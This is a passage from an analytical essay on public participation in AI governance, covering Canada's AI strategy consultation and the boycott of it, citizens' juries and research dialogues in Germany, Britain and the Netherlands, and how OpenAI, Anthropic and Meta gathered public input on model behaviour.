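BetaKit searched the published answers for keywords and found language about economic benefits in 35.6% of them and about harms in 34.6%. The method is crude, since an answer saying that AI raises no ethical problems would count as mentioning harm. Still, the result suggests a divided public. *The urban right to AI* (2026), a work on public space, argues that planners should use disagreement to decide when people need to deliberate, instead of treating it as a measurement failure. Canada's ministry could have invited some of its respondents to debate their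 differences.

The summary said that opinions were divided, but its conclusion reported a "general consensus" that public trust depends on factors such as transparency, certification and independent audits. Scassa noticed that the conclusion left out respondents' calls for strict regulation and penalties, which appear earlier in the document. In *Canada's new AI strategy is off to a bad start*, the political scientist Attard-Frost likewise objected that the ministry had turned conflicting visions into a false consensus. This objection is close to Mouffe's complaint about Habermas.

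In *An Illusion of Consensus*, the law professor Michael Geist (2026) found the same smoothing in the ministry's account of the experts' advice. He had two AI tools summarise the 32 task force reports and compared the results with the official version. The experts had warned that Canada was good at research but bad at turning it into products, and some thought grants did companies more harm than good. The official version presented every goal as equally important. Geist's comparison has some of the same weaknesses as the ministry's work, because he also relied on language models. But anyone can repeat it, because the ministry published the experts' reports and the raw survey data, for which Scassa gives it credit.

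#### The People's Consultation

Some of the boycotters set up their own process, the People's Consultation on AI, which opened on January 21, 2026. ICLMG, a civil liberties coalition that took part, writes in *Civil Society Launches People's Consultation on AI* (2026) that people could say whether Canada should adopt AI as well as how. They could write a basic or an expert submission, or hold a local discussion using a guide.

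The People's Consultation received 65 submissions, 12 of them from local discussions. Future of Good's *People’s Consultation on AI attracts 65 submissions to feds* (2026) reports that several dealt with lost jobs and income. The Canadian Muslim Lawyers Association wanted compulsory human rights assessments of AI in the public sector. One discussion group suggested taxing companies that benefit from AI and treating the technology as a shared public good, and a group of Vancouver parents objected that public debate treats AI as inevitable. On March 30 the lawyer Cynthia Khoo sent the submissions to the prime minister and other ministers. Khoo wrote in the covering letter in *Submissions from the People's Consultation on AI* (2026) that these views were missing from the official consultation because people lacked the capacity to respond or stayed away in protest.

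The critics also framed their own consultation. Their launch announcement said the submissions would help civil society respond to "the threats posed by AI", which was unlikely to attract many people enthusiastic about the technology. Carson (2026), in *People's Consultation on AI*, notes that open processes of this kind may struggle to represent the public and to influence policy.

#### What the strategy did about research

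Prime Minister Mark Carney announced the strategy, "AI for All", on June 4, 2026. It contains C$2.3 billion in spending, according to Swensrude (2026), in *Amii gets share of federal funding in AI strategy*. The various participants had asked for different things from research:

| Who | Position on research |
|---|---|
| Survey respondents, in the official summary | Invest in talent and computing; protect ethical standards and academic independence; start research programmes aligned with public needs; avoid short-term hype |
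| Task force | Keep the national AI institutes strong; recruit researchers faster; turn more research into products |
| Boycotters and the People's Consultation | Ask first whether AI's uses justify their human, environmental and democratic costs; little on specific research priorities |
| The strategy | Raise the number of publicly funded AI research chairs from 130 to nearly 200; C$130 million for commercialisation at the institutes; C$50 million for the AI Safety Institute; C$200 million for a first "mission" in health |

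The missions resemble the programmes that survey respondents wanted, and the commercialisation funding fits the experts' advice. ISED's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* says in general terms that it reflects what people told the government, but it does not trace any measure to their answers, so the government might have planned the missions anyway.

Charities and other non-governmental organisations had made a more unusual request in separate submissions, asking for union, Indigenous and feminist perspectives in research agendas and for lasting arrangements for participation. The strategy supports Indigenous-led AI projects and names participation as a principle, but its stated aim is for Canadians to shape "how AI is used", and it creates no forum in which they could help choose what researchers work on.

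The strategy also treats reluctance to use AI mainly as something to overcome. It reports that half of Canadians regard AI as a threat to humanity, and aims to raise the share of businesses using AI from 12% to 60% by 2034. Among firms that don't use AI, 78% told Statistics Canada that they could not see how it would benefit their goods or services. The strategy comments: "That is not resistance; it is a translation problem." Many of these firms may lack good information, but some may have looked into AI and decided against it. BetaKit's *We read every submission from Canada's AI task force* quotes a task force member's earlier, blunter call to "aggressively tackle the negative public sentiment" on AI.

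Canada did well on one of the critics' questions, because outsiders can check the summary against the original answers, but it did badly on most of the others. Respondents could not change the survey or find out what effect their answers had, and they had no remedy if the government ignored them. That falls short of sharing power, though the government never promised to share it. The exercise was participation-washing if ministers had already made up their minds, as the boycotters believed, but the published documents don't show whether they had.

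### A ban until the public agrees

While Canada's survey was open, campaigners elsewhere proposed giving the public much more power over AI research. On October 22, 2025, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published the Statement on Superintelligence. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at almost all mental tasks. The ban would last until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that the work can be done safely. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and more than 100,000 other people have signed the statement.

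The statement reverses the burden of proof. Under Canada's strategy, the government pursues wider use of AI and tries to persuade doubters. Under the ban, companies would have to stop until people had agreed, and silence would not count as agreement. The public could then veto a line of research, a power that none of the consultations described so far offered.

The statement does not specify how anyone would show that the public had agreed. A poll is the cheapest method, and the institute published one with the statement. In it, 64% of American adults said that developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or should never build it. Polls can show a lack of consent more easily than they can show consent. If most people object, there is clearly no strong support, but a majority in favour might not last once people learned more about the risks. Answers would also depend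 on the wording, and companies that wanted the ban lifted could spend heavily on advertising before the poll.

Someone would also have to decide which public counts. Suppose 70% of people in China, 40% in the United States and 45% in the European Union wanted to lift the ban. That would be about 60% of their combined population, although most Americans and most Europeans would be opposed. Requiring a majority in every country would protect them, but would also let a very small country block everyone else.

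A referendum or a vote in parliament would be more formal than a poll, and people could hold politicians responsible for the result. Deliberation beforehand would make the answer better informed. For Mouffe, though, no procedure could show that the public as a whole had consented, because some people would still be opposed and would have to live with the consequences. She would want them to be able to reopen the decision. Most laws can be reopened, but this decision may not be if a superintelligent system escapes human control, which is a strong reason to set the threshold for approval well above a bare majority.

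### Whom organised groups represent

The signatories of the statement and the Canadian letter chose themselves. The usual reply to the critics is that organised groups are no more representative than the panels they criticise, and often less. A citizens' assembly at least tries to resemble the population, whereas a campaign attracts people who already feel strongly, and its staff often answer to donors. Unions have a better claim to be representative because members elect their leaders, but only about three in ten Canadian employees belong to one, and a freelance translator who loses work to AI may have nobody to organise a strike for her.

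Pressure also favours whoever can apply the most of it. Companies can lobby, sue and threaten to leave, and they usually have more money than their opponents. Critics can answer that companies will do this whether or not anyone else organises, so a public that relies on invitations is weaker. That is true, but it is a reason to organise while still taking part in official processes, rather than to abandon them.

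### The cost of refusing

Refusing to take part can also leave a consultation to industry. Canada's boycotters objected that the consultation favoured business, and then stayed away from it. If all 275 signatories had answered the survey, they would have made up only about 2% of respondents, though the larger organisations could have urged their members to respond too. Other non-governmental organisations put detailed proposals into the official record, and the boycotters mainly gave up the chance to do the same.

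In return for boycotting the consultation, the critics got publicity and avoided lending their names to a process they thought dishonest. But unlike the European Commission, which had wanted to keep companies in its expert group, Canada's government did not depend on its critics' cooperation. It finished the consultation on schedule, called it the largest in the ministry's history, and did not mention the boycott in the summary.

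A group can join an official process and still endorse an alternative. One of CUPE's researchers sat on the task force, while the union's national president endorsed the People's Consultation and called for strong laws to protect workers.

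## Can citizens usefully direct publicly funded research?

Canada's government asked the public how to speed up AI research, but not which research not to do. The "AI and Freedom" citizens' jury, held in the German state of Baden-Württemberg in autumn 2024, looked more closely at who should influence such choices. Its task was to work out how the public should take part in publicly funded AI research. Funders in nanotechnology, medicine and Dutch science policy had tried to involve the public years earlier, so there has been more time to see the results.

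### The jury in Baden-Württemberg

The University of Tübingen started the jury in January 2024 with money from a national programme for top-level university research and a grant from the Volkswagen Foundation. The organisers drew one municipality from each of the state's four administrative districts: a city, a medium-sized town, a small town and a village. According to *Citizens' jury wants more participation in AI research* (2025), they invited 3,239 randomly selected people, and 156 (4.8%) were interested. From these they chose 40 who roughly matched the state's population in age, gender, education, place of residence and migration background. The response rate was even lower than the 7% in Belgium, so the jury probably had too few people who don't care about AI.

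The members met on four Saturdays between September 21 and November 23, with an event open to the public the day before each session. Members received travel costs and an allowance. Working groups on medicine, transport and the media drafted proposals, and all the members discussed and voted on them. A few members then edited the text with a journalist's help. Members who disagreed with a passage could have their own wording recorded.

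#### From lectures to daily life

The first session included about four hours of talks on AI. Robin Schleser, a juror in his early twenties who works with AI every day, told Schild in *Finally having a say on AI* that he thought this gave everyone enough knowledge to join in. But Anika Kaiser of the project team recalls, in an interview published as the University of Tübingen's *“AI and Freedom” citizens’ council* (2025), that members spent the first two sessions mostly trying to understand unfamiliar material and find words for it. Some told Patrick Klügel, who led the project, that they couldn't form an opinion because they weren't experts.

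In the third session the organisers took the members on an "imaginary journey" through an ordinary day, asking what they would like to automate and which technology annoyed them because it kept making mistakes. People who had never spoken in a session before, most of them women, brought up care work, planning family meals and dealing with public authorities.

This resembles Lynn Sanders's proposal to begin with people's own stories. The only evidence is the organisers' impressions, and some members might have begun to speak up by the third meeting anyway. The new subjects had little effect on the outcome, since none of the jury's nine recommendations mentions care at home or public authorities.

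#### The nine recommendations

The recommendations, published in the University of Tübingen's *Bürgerrat empfiehlt bürgernahe KI-Forschung* (2025), fall into three groups:

| Group | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Research topics | Give high priority to research on AI in health care and on AI in the media and its social consequences, and consider society's priorities when choosing topics |
| Infrastructure | Build a secure system through which citizens and patients can donate data, with elected bodies to check that researchers use it ethically |
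| Infrastructure | Explain through advertisements, doctors and events what donated, anonymised health data can achieve, so that people can decide for themselves |
| Infrastructure | Make it easier to donate data for research on traffic and public transport |
| Ways of taking part | Collect citizens' proposals for AI research, require a minimum number of supporters, have experts check them, and provide public money to carry them out |
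| Ways of taking part | Set up permanent citizens' councils to advise on AI research about transport, such as self-driving cars and safer cycle paths |
| Ways of taking part | Connect AI researchers, patients and family doctors better |
| Ways of taking part | Explain AI research in plain language, for example on websites and at open days |
| Ways of taking part | Be open about the uncertainties of AI in transport and health care, so that nobody feels falsely secure |

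Only the first recommendation is mainly about what researchers should study, and it is broad. This is largely because the organisers had asked the jury about forms of participation. Schleser also thought the members could not demand changes to the content of basic research. None of the nine recommendations proposes stopping or slowing any research, and Klügel was surprised that the members had not concentrated more on regulation.

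AI researchers would welcome most of the list, especially the three proposals that would give them more data. The collection point for citizens' proposals would change more, because it would come with funding. Citizens could propose research without waiting to be asked, although the collection point's experts could still reject any proposal.

#### What happened afterwards

The jury gave its paper to the state's science minister, Petra Olschowski, on March 10, 2025, and she informed the cabinet of the results the next day. She had spent an hour with the members at an earlier meeting, but they had only about 20 minutes to present several months of work, which disappointed Rainer Hellberg, the oldest of them. According to Schleser, the minister felt vindicated and said the state was already working on some of the same things, such as a cloud service for exchanging health data. He knew of no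 concrete plan to start anything new.

On March 31, Tübingen's research cluster on machine learning for science discussed how it might implement the recommendations. The other main recipient was Cyber Valley, a network of research institutes, companies and public bodies in the region. Its Public Advisory Board discussed the recommendations with jurors and guests in Stuttgart on July 2. Cyber Valley's *Democracy & AI* (2025), the invitation to that evening, listed talks, discussion and a look at how AI research could improve the city's transport.

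In March 2026 the state government reviewed its work on public participation. According to Staatsministerium Baden-Württemberg's *Abschlussbericht Kabinettsausschuss für Zivilgesellschaft und Bürgerbeteiligung*, the jury's paper "inspired" the cluster and Cyber Valley to work out closer cooperation with civil society. The report doesn't mention any project, budget or rule that resulted. The government would probably have included a concrete result if it had known of one, since the report presents the jury as an example of successful participation.

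The same report describes a forum with a much clearer effect. In July 2025, 51 randomly chosen citizens examined the state's draft law on smoking in public places. The government then added smoking bans at outdoor swimming pools, amusement parks and zoos. Right after the cabinet decided, a minister and a state councillor explained the decision to the participants by video.

The government had asked the smoking forum for advice, and the forum had a bill to amend. The university, not the ministry, convened the AI jury, which had no pending decision to influence and addressed bodies that were free to ignore it. In January 2025 Klügel said he would call the project a success if many AI research institutions had effective strategies for involving citizens within two or three years. It is slightly too early to judge the project by that test.

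### Eighty-eight people and a £15 million call

A public dialogue in Britain came much closer to changing what researchers worked on. In 2008 the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), which funds university research, planned to spend £15 million on nanotechnology for health care. Nanotechnology uses structures millionths of a millimetre in size. The field was too broad for a single call for proposals, so the council consulted scientists, doctors and companies, who helped identify six possible topics.

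Soft Machines' *Public Engagement and Nanotechnology*, a blog article by the physicist Richard Jones, describes what the council did next. Groups of 22 people met twice in each of London, Sheffield, Glasgow and Swansea. They read material that an expert committee had approved, and discussed the six topics with scientists and social scientists. Council staff also attended, which many participants took as a sign that the council was serious.

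The participants liked early diagnosis best, followed by delivering drugs more precisely to the diseased part of the body. They were less keen on controlling germs, regenerating tissue and developing new drugs. Their biggest misgivings were about "theranostics", devices that detect a problem in the body and release the treatment automatically. Jones told Corbyn (2008), in *Nanotech research funding halted by a thumbs-down from the public*, that scientists had been really excited by the idea but the public thought it gave a gadget too much control. People wanted technology that would help them look after their own health.

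In June the council invited proposals on early diagnosis and drug delivery, the public's two favourites. A random choice of two topics from six would have matched the public's only once in 15 times, but the council's expert advisers were not choosing at random. They had also heard from doctors, industry and other scientists, and may have liked early diagnosis for the same reasons as the public. Jones denied that the decision rested purely on the will of the public, but knew of no other consultation that had tangibly determined funding. He advised the council and sat on the dialogue's steering committee, so he had some interest in its success.

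The headline of Corbyn's article exaggerated. In a letter to the editor, Blackwell, the council's senior manager for nanotechnology, pointed out that the council had set priorities for only one funding call. Researchers could still apply for theranostics funding outside that call, and the council would judge their proposals on quality. It also promised to tell applicants and reviewers about the public's concerns, so that these could influence how the chosen projects were carried out.

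### The Dutch National Research Agenda

The British participants had to choose from topics others had selected. In 2015 the Dutch government instead let anyone propose questions for a national research agenda, and received about 11,700. The consultancy Technopolis Group gives "Is the universe a computer?" as an example of the more fundamental questions.

Scientists, companies and civil society organisations could also submit questions. One question from NCK, a Dutch network of coastal researchers, was whether the Wadden Sea would survive sea-level rise. The total therefore doesn't show how many questions came from lay people.

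Juries of leading researchers grouped the submissions, and after three conferences the organisers had 140 broad questions, about one for every 84 submitted. They connected these through wider themes, or "routes". According to NWO-I's *NWO and the Dutch National Research Agenda* (2016), the government adopted 16 routes as a starting point and left researchers and their institutions to develop them further. The agenda later had 25 routes.

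The research council NWO has run the agenda since 2018, with a budget of €130 million a year, according to Research Professional News' *The Dutch Research Agenda incorporates thousands of questions submitted by the public*. Cursor's *Dutch Research Agenda distributes €93 million* reports that 21 groups of universities, companies and other organisations shared €93 million in one round. One of their questions was how climate-proof the Dutch coast is. Coastal researchers had asked something similar in 2015, and a resident of a coastal village may have too. Because so many questions were merged, it is hard to tell whose question the funded research addresses.

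The Dutch sociologist Herman van de Werfhorst gives his opinion of the exercise in the title of his chapter, *The Art of Asking Questions, and why Scientists Are Better at it* (2017). But he also thinks that if society can influence the agenda, universities will find it easier to defend basic research that brings no direct economic or social return. That would benefit scientists, but if the public's questions changed nothing, the exercise would also be participation-washing.

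### What patients want studied

Medicine has better evidence on whether lay people's priorities differ from researchers', because public registers list the clinical trials under way. The James Lind Alliance, founded in Britain in 2004, brings patients, carers and clinicians together to set priorities for one condition at a time. It takes its name from a naval surgeon who tested treatments for scurvy in 1747. Its method has three main steps:

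1. Patients, carers and clinicians submit questions that they would like research to answer.
2. The organisers check these against existing studies and remove the ones that already have reliable answers.
3. Participants shorten the list in a survey, and a smaller group agrees on the ten most important questions at a workshop.

In 2015 Sally Crowe and colleagues compared the treatments named in the alliance's early priorities with those in registered trials. Drugs made up 18% of the treatments that patients and clinicians wanted tested, but 37% of those in non-commercial trials and 86% of those in commercial ones. Patients and clinicians more often wanted research on psychological and physical therapies, or on how health services work. For Parkinson's disease, their top question in 2014 was how to reduce balance problems and falls.

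Part of the difference comes from how the priorities are chosen. Patients and clinicians list unanswered questions, and fewer of these may be about drugs because companies have good reason to test drugs themselves. Non-commercial trials are a more informative comparison because public funders and charities don't need a product to sell. Drugs were still about twice as common in those trials as in the priorities.

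Patients and clinicians also set the priorities jointly, so the lists cannot show what patients would have chosen alone. Joint priorities are an advantage when deciding what to fund, since a nurse may know that a treatment is impractical and a patient may know that it is unbearable. Britain's public funder of health research has coordinated the alliance since 2013, which gives the priorities a way to get funded.

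The alliance's method would suit AI research best where people have already experienced the problem. People with slurred speech can list the situations in which voice assistants fail them, just as people with Parkinson's can describe a fall. But they have no comparable experience of a general-purpose system that nobody has built yet.

### What lay people noticed and what they could not judge

In these cases lay people mostly contributed knowledge of what it is like to live with an illness or a machine. Scientists knew that theranostics might work, but had thought less about whether patients would want a device to make decisions for them. After the nanotechnology dialogue, one physical scientist admitted that patients' views had hardly figured in planning the research. Doubleday and Teubner quote this remark in *Public Dialogue Review* (2012), a study of 14 dialogues and consultations run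 by British research councils, six of which they examined closely.

Research council staff, interviewed for an evaluation of the nanotechnology dialogue, found the ranking of the six topics useful but the reasons behind it more valuable. The reasons can also guide later decisions. If a funder knows that theranostics came last because people dislike losing control, it can look for the same problem in an AI system that adjusts a patient's medicine, or ask engineers to let the patient overrule the system.

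Some concerns came up repeatedly in the dialogues. Participants usually supported the research if it met a clear social need and its benefits were shared fairly. They accepted that companies had a part in research but thought society should set the agenda for public money. In the dialogue on synthetic biology, some also worried that the science was moving too fast. These concerns are now so familiar that a funder could consider them without convening anyone, and reserve dialogues for questions whose answers it cannot predict.

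Doubleday and Teubner attribute the agreement partly to how the organisers framed the discussions. The organisers presented a problem and the research that might solve it, so participants were mostly reacting to proposals for more technology. The Belgian and German panels on AI started from a similar position, which may partly explain why they also asked for more research.

Participants were much less comfortable comparing whole fields. In a 2010 forum on environmental change, some found it too difficult to rank types of research on adapting to a changing climate. Doubleday and Teubner conclude that lay people lack the expertise to weigh the trade-offs in dividing limited money among many areas. Kitcher's division of labour helps because experts can estimate what each programme might achieve before citizens compare the possible outcomes. But someone still has to reduce thousands of possible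 projects to a few comparable options, which gives that person a great deal of influence. In the Tübingen case, the jurors could reasonably put health care high on the list, but four Saturdays would not have prepared them to choose between two methods of training a model to read scans.

### When funders took notice

The four exercises differed in who wrote the options and in whether anyone had a decision to make.

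| Exercise | Who wrote the options | Decision or money attached |
|---|---|---|
| AI and Freedom | The jurors | None |
| EPSRC dialogue | Scientists, doctors and companies | A £15 million call, a few months later |
| Dutch agenda | Anyone, but researchers merged the questions | No fixed sum at first; later €130 million a year |
| James Lind Alliance | Patients, carers and clinicians | Usually none at the time, but a public funder coordinates the work |

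The British dialogue had the most visible effect because the council had money to spend, a short list of options and a deadline. Its timing also avoided much of Collingridge's dilemma, because the topics were specific enough to discuss but no researcher had yet received a grant from the call.

Doubleday and Teubner found that whenever a dialogue had a positive impact, the relevant decision-makers had been involved in some way. Good methods were necessary but not sufficient. It also mattered that organisers planned the dialogue around a particular decision, that senior managers and researchers visibly supported it, that advisers connected it to the council's other work, and that the council had staff who could learn from the results. All six dialogues they examined closely had some impact, so they had no failures for comparison. Baden-Württemberg's two panels offer a partial comparison, although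 adding a smoking ban to a bill is easier than adding citizens' wishes to a research programme.

There is little systematic evidence beyond such cases. d'Angelo, Deshpande and colleagues (2021) reviewed the field for the British government in *The use of public engagement for technological innovation* and found that few exercises had been formally evaluated. They too concluded that influencing policy usually requires the support of the right people.

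Dialogues are also expensive. The one on synthetic biology had a budget of £334,000, equal to about 2% of the nanotechnology call but more than the median American federal grant for AI research. Consulting people in this way makes sense for a large programme, but hardly ever for a single project.

People seem more willing to take part if they can influence the money. Dreyer, Kosow and colleagues (2021), in *Public engagement with research*, showed 87 people in five European countries three imaginary invitations: to an informal science café, to a day of discussion for a research ministry, and to a board that would advise a funder on research proposals over four weekends in two years. Participants found the discussion day and the board attractive, and thought the board was the best way to bring about real change. Few people may actually give up four weekends. Participants named lack of time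 and money as barriers, along with lack of impact, which a funder can do more about.

### The objection from scientific freedom

Germany's constitution protects the freedom of research, and many scientists elsewhere consider that freedom just as important, for good historical reasons. The Soviet state imposed Trofim Lysenko's false theories of heredity on biologists for decades, which damaged both crops and careers. A citizens' jury is far less coercive than Stalin's government was, but it can still be wrong about which ideas are worth pursuing. Polanyi's point that nobody can foresee what research will be good for applies to lay people at least as much as to planners.

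*Partizipatives Agenda-Setting*, a paper by members of the Hightech-Forum, which advised the German government on innovation, supports public participation but argues that researchers must be free to choose their topics and methods. It also argues that nobody should subject the search for fundamentally new knowledge to a political purpose, even one that society supposedly wants. It distinguishes the agendas that scientists negotiate among themselves from those that ministries set when they design funding programmes, and recommends involving the public in the latter.

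That distinction answers much of the objection. A scientist who wanted to work on theranostics in 2008 lost the chance to apply to one funding call, but could still do the research and seek money elsewhere. Freedom to study a subject does not include a right to a particular grant. Ministries also choose themes without consulting the public, and companies influence universities through the projects they pay for. Researchers who accept these practices have little reason to object merely because a ministry consults citizens before choosing.

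The objection becomes stronger if themed programmes take most of the money. A professor of machine learning who cannot pay for computing time can work on an unpopular idea only in theory. Funders can protect such work by reserving a substantial part of their budget for proposals that scientists judge on merit, whatever the subject. The public might not oppose this. Participants in the British dialogue on stem cells came to value basic research more as the workshops went on, although those who discussed nanotechnology preferred applications that would bring benefits fairly soon.

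A related objection is that a science minister answers to parliament, not to a few dozen people in a workshop. In *Connecting public dialogue with policy in nanomedicine*, Jones (2008) responded to critics of public involvement by arguing that taxpayers should have a voice in research that costs them a lot of money. He added that listening to them might improve decisions about applied research, though he thought this still needed testing. In the nanotechnology case, the council made the final decision and remained accountable for it, so the dialogue took no power from parliament.

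The Tübingen jurors did not question scientific freedom, and Klügel said that researchers had no obligation to follow their advice. But people who are free to reject advice can still be required to respond to it. The ministry, the cluster and Cyber Valley could each publish which of the nine recommendations they accept and why they reject the others, without requiring researchers to change their experiments.

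## Do AI companies act on what the public tells them?

AI companies don't need taxpayers' approval for their research, so they have less reason than a public funder to ask the public for advice. Still, since 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have asked thousands of people how AI models should behave, and some of the answers changed a model or the rules written for it. The companies have been much less willing to ask what they should build, how fast, and with how much money.

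### OpenAI's ten grants

In May 2023 OpenAI launched Democratic Inputs to AI, a programme offering ten grants of $100,000 each for experiments in deciding democratically what rules AI systems should follow. Nearly 1,000 teams from 113 countries applied. OpenAI suggested questions such as whether a chatbot should criticise public figures and how it should present disputed views. The company said at the start that the answers would not bind it, at least for now.

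The winning teams mostly developed and tested methods. The Meaning Alignment Institute asked about 500 Americans which values should guide ChatGPT when, for example, a girl considering an abortion asks it for advice. Another team used language models to condense many people's written opinions into a few statements that represent large groups in proportion to their size. Several teams had trouble recruiting people with poor internet access, and some found that opinions changed from one day to the next.

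When OpenAI reported on the grants in January 2024, it announced a new team, Collective Alignment, to collect public views on its models' behaviour and build them into its systems. It did not announce changes to any model. The grants paid for research on how to consult the public, and OpenAI's own consultation came the following year.

### A constitution written by the public

Anthropic had a more direct way to use the public's views, because changing the "constitution" it uses to train its Claude models would change the models. In 2023 the constitution was a list of written principles. The model criticised and rewrote its own answers using these principles, and further training rewarded the answers that fitted them best.

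*Let the Public Govern AI*, an article in Tech Policy Press, describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, gathered 1,000 people to draft such a constitution. The organisers recruited American adults who roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and region, but screened out people unfamiliar with AI. Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 34 per statement, so most participants never voted on most statements.

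Polis sorted the participants into two groups with similar voting records. To find principles that both groups supported, the organisers used a measure called group-aware consensus, which multiplies the estimated agreement in each group:

C = (A₁ + 1)/(V₁ + 2) × (A₂ + 1)/(V₂ + 2)

V is the number of people in a group who voted on the statement, and A is the number who agreed with it. Adding 1 to A and 2 to V keeps a few matching votes from counting as unanimous agreement. Suppose 20 people from the first group and 14 from the second vote on two statements. If 18 and 9 of them agree with the first statement, it scores 19/22 × 10/16, or about 0.54. If 20 and 4 agree with the second, it scores 21/22 × 5/16, or about 0.30, even though 71% of all voters agree with it.

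The measure protects the smaller group but also excludes anything the two groups disagree about. Participants were divided over whether AI should put the common good or individual liberty first, and the constitution included neither principle. Mouffe would object that this left out the most political question.

#### Two models compared

Anthropic removed duplicate statements, rewrote the rest in the style of its existing principles and trained a model on them. It then compared this model with one trained on its own constitution. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues reported the results in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024).

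About half of the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and more often described what a model should do than what it should avoid. The two models did equally well on language and mathematics tests, and people who chatted with them found them about equally helpful and harmless. On a test for social stereotypes, the public's model was less biased in all nine categories, including disability.

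Lay people's principles improved the model in one respect without making it less capable. The comparison can't show whether the improvement came from the participants' judgment or from the way Anthropic edited their statements.

In March 2024 Anthropic said it had added a principle from this research, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. This is one of the few cases where an outsider can trace an idea from a public exercise to a company's main product.

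Anthropic has since replaced the list of principles with a much longer document. The company still sought comments from outsiders in various fields and traditions, but it now presents the result as its own view. *Claude's new constitution* (2026) calls the document a description of "Anthropic's vision for Claude's values and behavior".

### One thousand people rank ChatGPT's answers

OpenAI's equivalent of the constitution is the Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions pilot studies with around 1,000 people as preparation for broader public input. The company then published a full exercise in August 2025.

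OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes about 1,000 participants in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. All had to be able to read English. Each saw between five and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, with four possible answers to each. Participants ranked the answers, explained their choices and could write their own criteria for a good answer, but they did not read the Model Spec.

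OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. Its rankings matched the participants' about 80% of the time. Four answers form six pairs, so if OpenAI counted agreement pair by pair, the model's ranking matched an average participant's on nearly five of the six, compared with three for a random ranking. Most of the disagreement was about political, sexual or graphic content and about criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

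The figure is weaker evidence of public approval than it seems. OpenAI concedes that it chose the prompts and wrote the answers, and that it had already trained the ranking model on data about human preferences, which may have made agreement more likely.

#### From rankings to rules

OpenAI tried two methods of turning the disagreements into proposals. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns, suggested changes to the Model Spec and kept those that brought its ranking closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether the participants' explanations supported them. The researcher inferred that people would want ChatGPT to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed, but no researcher could read the responses of a million people.

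OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. It adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility. Reviewers considered risks that the participants had not been asked to weigh, such as whether a more permissive rule would let someone manipulate people on a large scale. This concern is reasonable, because a person who likes a persuasive political message may not want a campaign to send a different one to every voter. But OpenAI could have explained the concern to the participants and asked them again. It did not show them the final proposals either, so nobody knows whether they would have recognised their own views in them.

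*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) reports that critics use the term "pseudo-participation" for exercises in which people only choose between ready-made options. OpenAI's participants had somewhat more freedom because they could give reasons and write criteria. But they could not propose that ChatGPT stay out of some area of life altogether unless OpenAI had already written an answer along those lines.

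OpenAI published its data and its reasons for accepting or rejecting proposals, which the governments of Colombia and the United States failed to do in their consultations. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company is investing in collective alignment to help "keep humanity in control" of how people use AI and how it behaves.

### Meta's forums

Meta, the owner of Facebook, has used Fishkin's deliberative polls. In 2023 it worked on a forum with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs, and the Behavioural Insights Team, a British consultancy. According to Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology*, the forum had 1,545 participants from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, who gave their views before and after deliberating. Democracy Technologies, a news site, reports that they attended two online sessions, one on the principles that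 should guide chatbots when they give advice and the other on how chatbots should interact with people and help them interact with others.

In this forum and a later one on chatbots and agents, participants were generally open to many uses of chatbots as long as companies kept users properly informed. This finding is useful to companies, though the demand for information is unsurprising.

#### Measuring a change of mind

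In a deliberative poll, a control group lets researchers separate the effect of deliberation from everything else that happened in the meantime. Suppose support for letting a chatbot remember past conversations rises from 50% to 62% among participants. In the control group, it rises from 50% to 54%, perhaps because of a popular new product. The estimated effect of deliberation is then

(62 − 50) − (54 − 50) = 8 percentage points

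*Deliberating AI in India* (Serban) reports a baseline survey of 1,068 people. Of the 570 in the treatment and control groups, 271 completed the second survey after deliberating. Before the discussion, participants were enthusiastic about using AI to find information and least excited about using it for social interaction. A company that looked only at how much time people spend with AI companions might conclude the opposite.

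#### Six companies ask about agents

In November 2025 the Stanford lab held a joint forum for six companies: Cohere, DoorDash, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not among them. The forum was about AI agents, which can plan and act on a user's behalf. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, 503 people from the United States and India read briefing material, questioned experts and talked in small groups on an online platform. Academics and non-profit organisations, including the Collective Intelligence Project, checked the material for balance.

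Participants liked agents for repetitive or low-risk tasks and were wary of them in medicine and finance. They were more open to these riskier uses if an agent had to protect privacy and ask for approval before it completed an action. They also wanted agents to ask about a user's cultural norms instead of guessing them from location or language.

Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* lists the forum's guiding questions as how AI agents should be used and where users see the most value in them. These questions are closer to the research agenda than questions about tone are, because a company could respond to the answers by moving engineers from financial agents to tools for repetitive office work. But the questions assumed that the companies would build agents of some kind.

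Neither Stanford's announcement nor Meta's summary includes percentages from before and after the discussions, or an example of a product that a company changed. Joelle Pineau, Cohere's chief AI officer, said the participants' views underscored the importance of the company's existing focus on security, privacy and safeguards. She may well be right, but this doesn't show that Cohere acted on those views, because the company already had that focus.

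Meta has sometimes responded faster to public pressure. In August 2025 Reuters reported that the company's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Meta removed that passage from the rules after Reuters asked about it.

Stanford has announced another forum for 2026, with more companies and a wider range of subjects. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* explains that the organisers are in a hurry because companies are already releasing agents, and so are in effect making the decisions while others debate them.

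### Anthropic's interviews and dialogues in 2026

In March 2026 Anthropic published the largest exercise so far. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* reports that nearly 81,000 Claude users described how they used AI, what they hoped it could make possible and what they feared it might do. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* says they lived in 159 countries and that many wanted more time for life outside work. A worker in Colombia said AI had made it possible to cook with a parent instead of finishing tasks.

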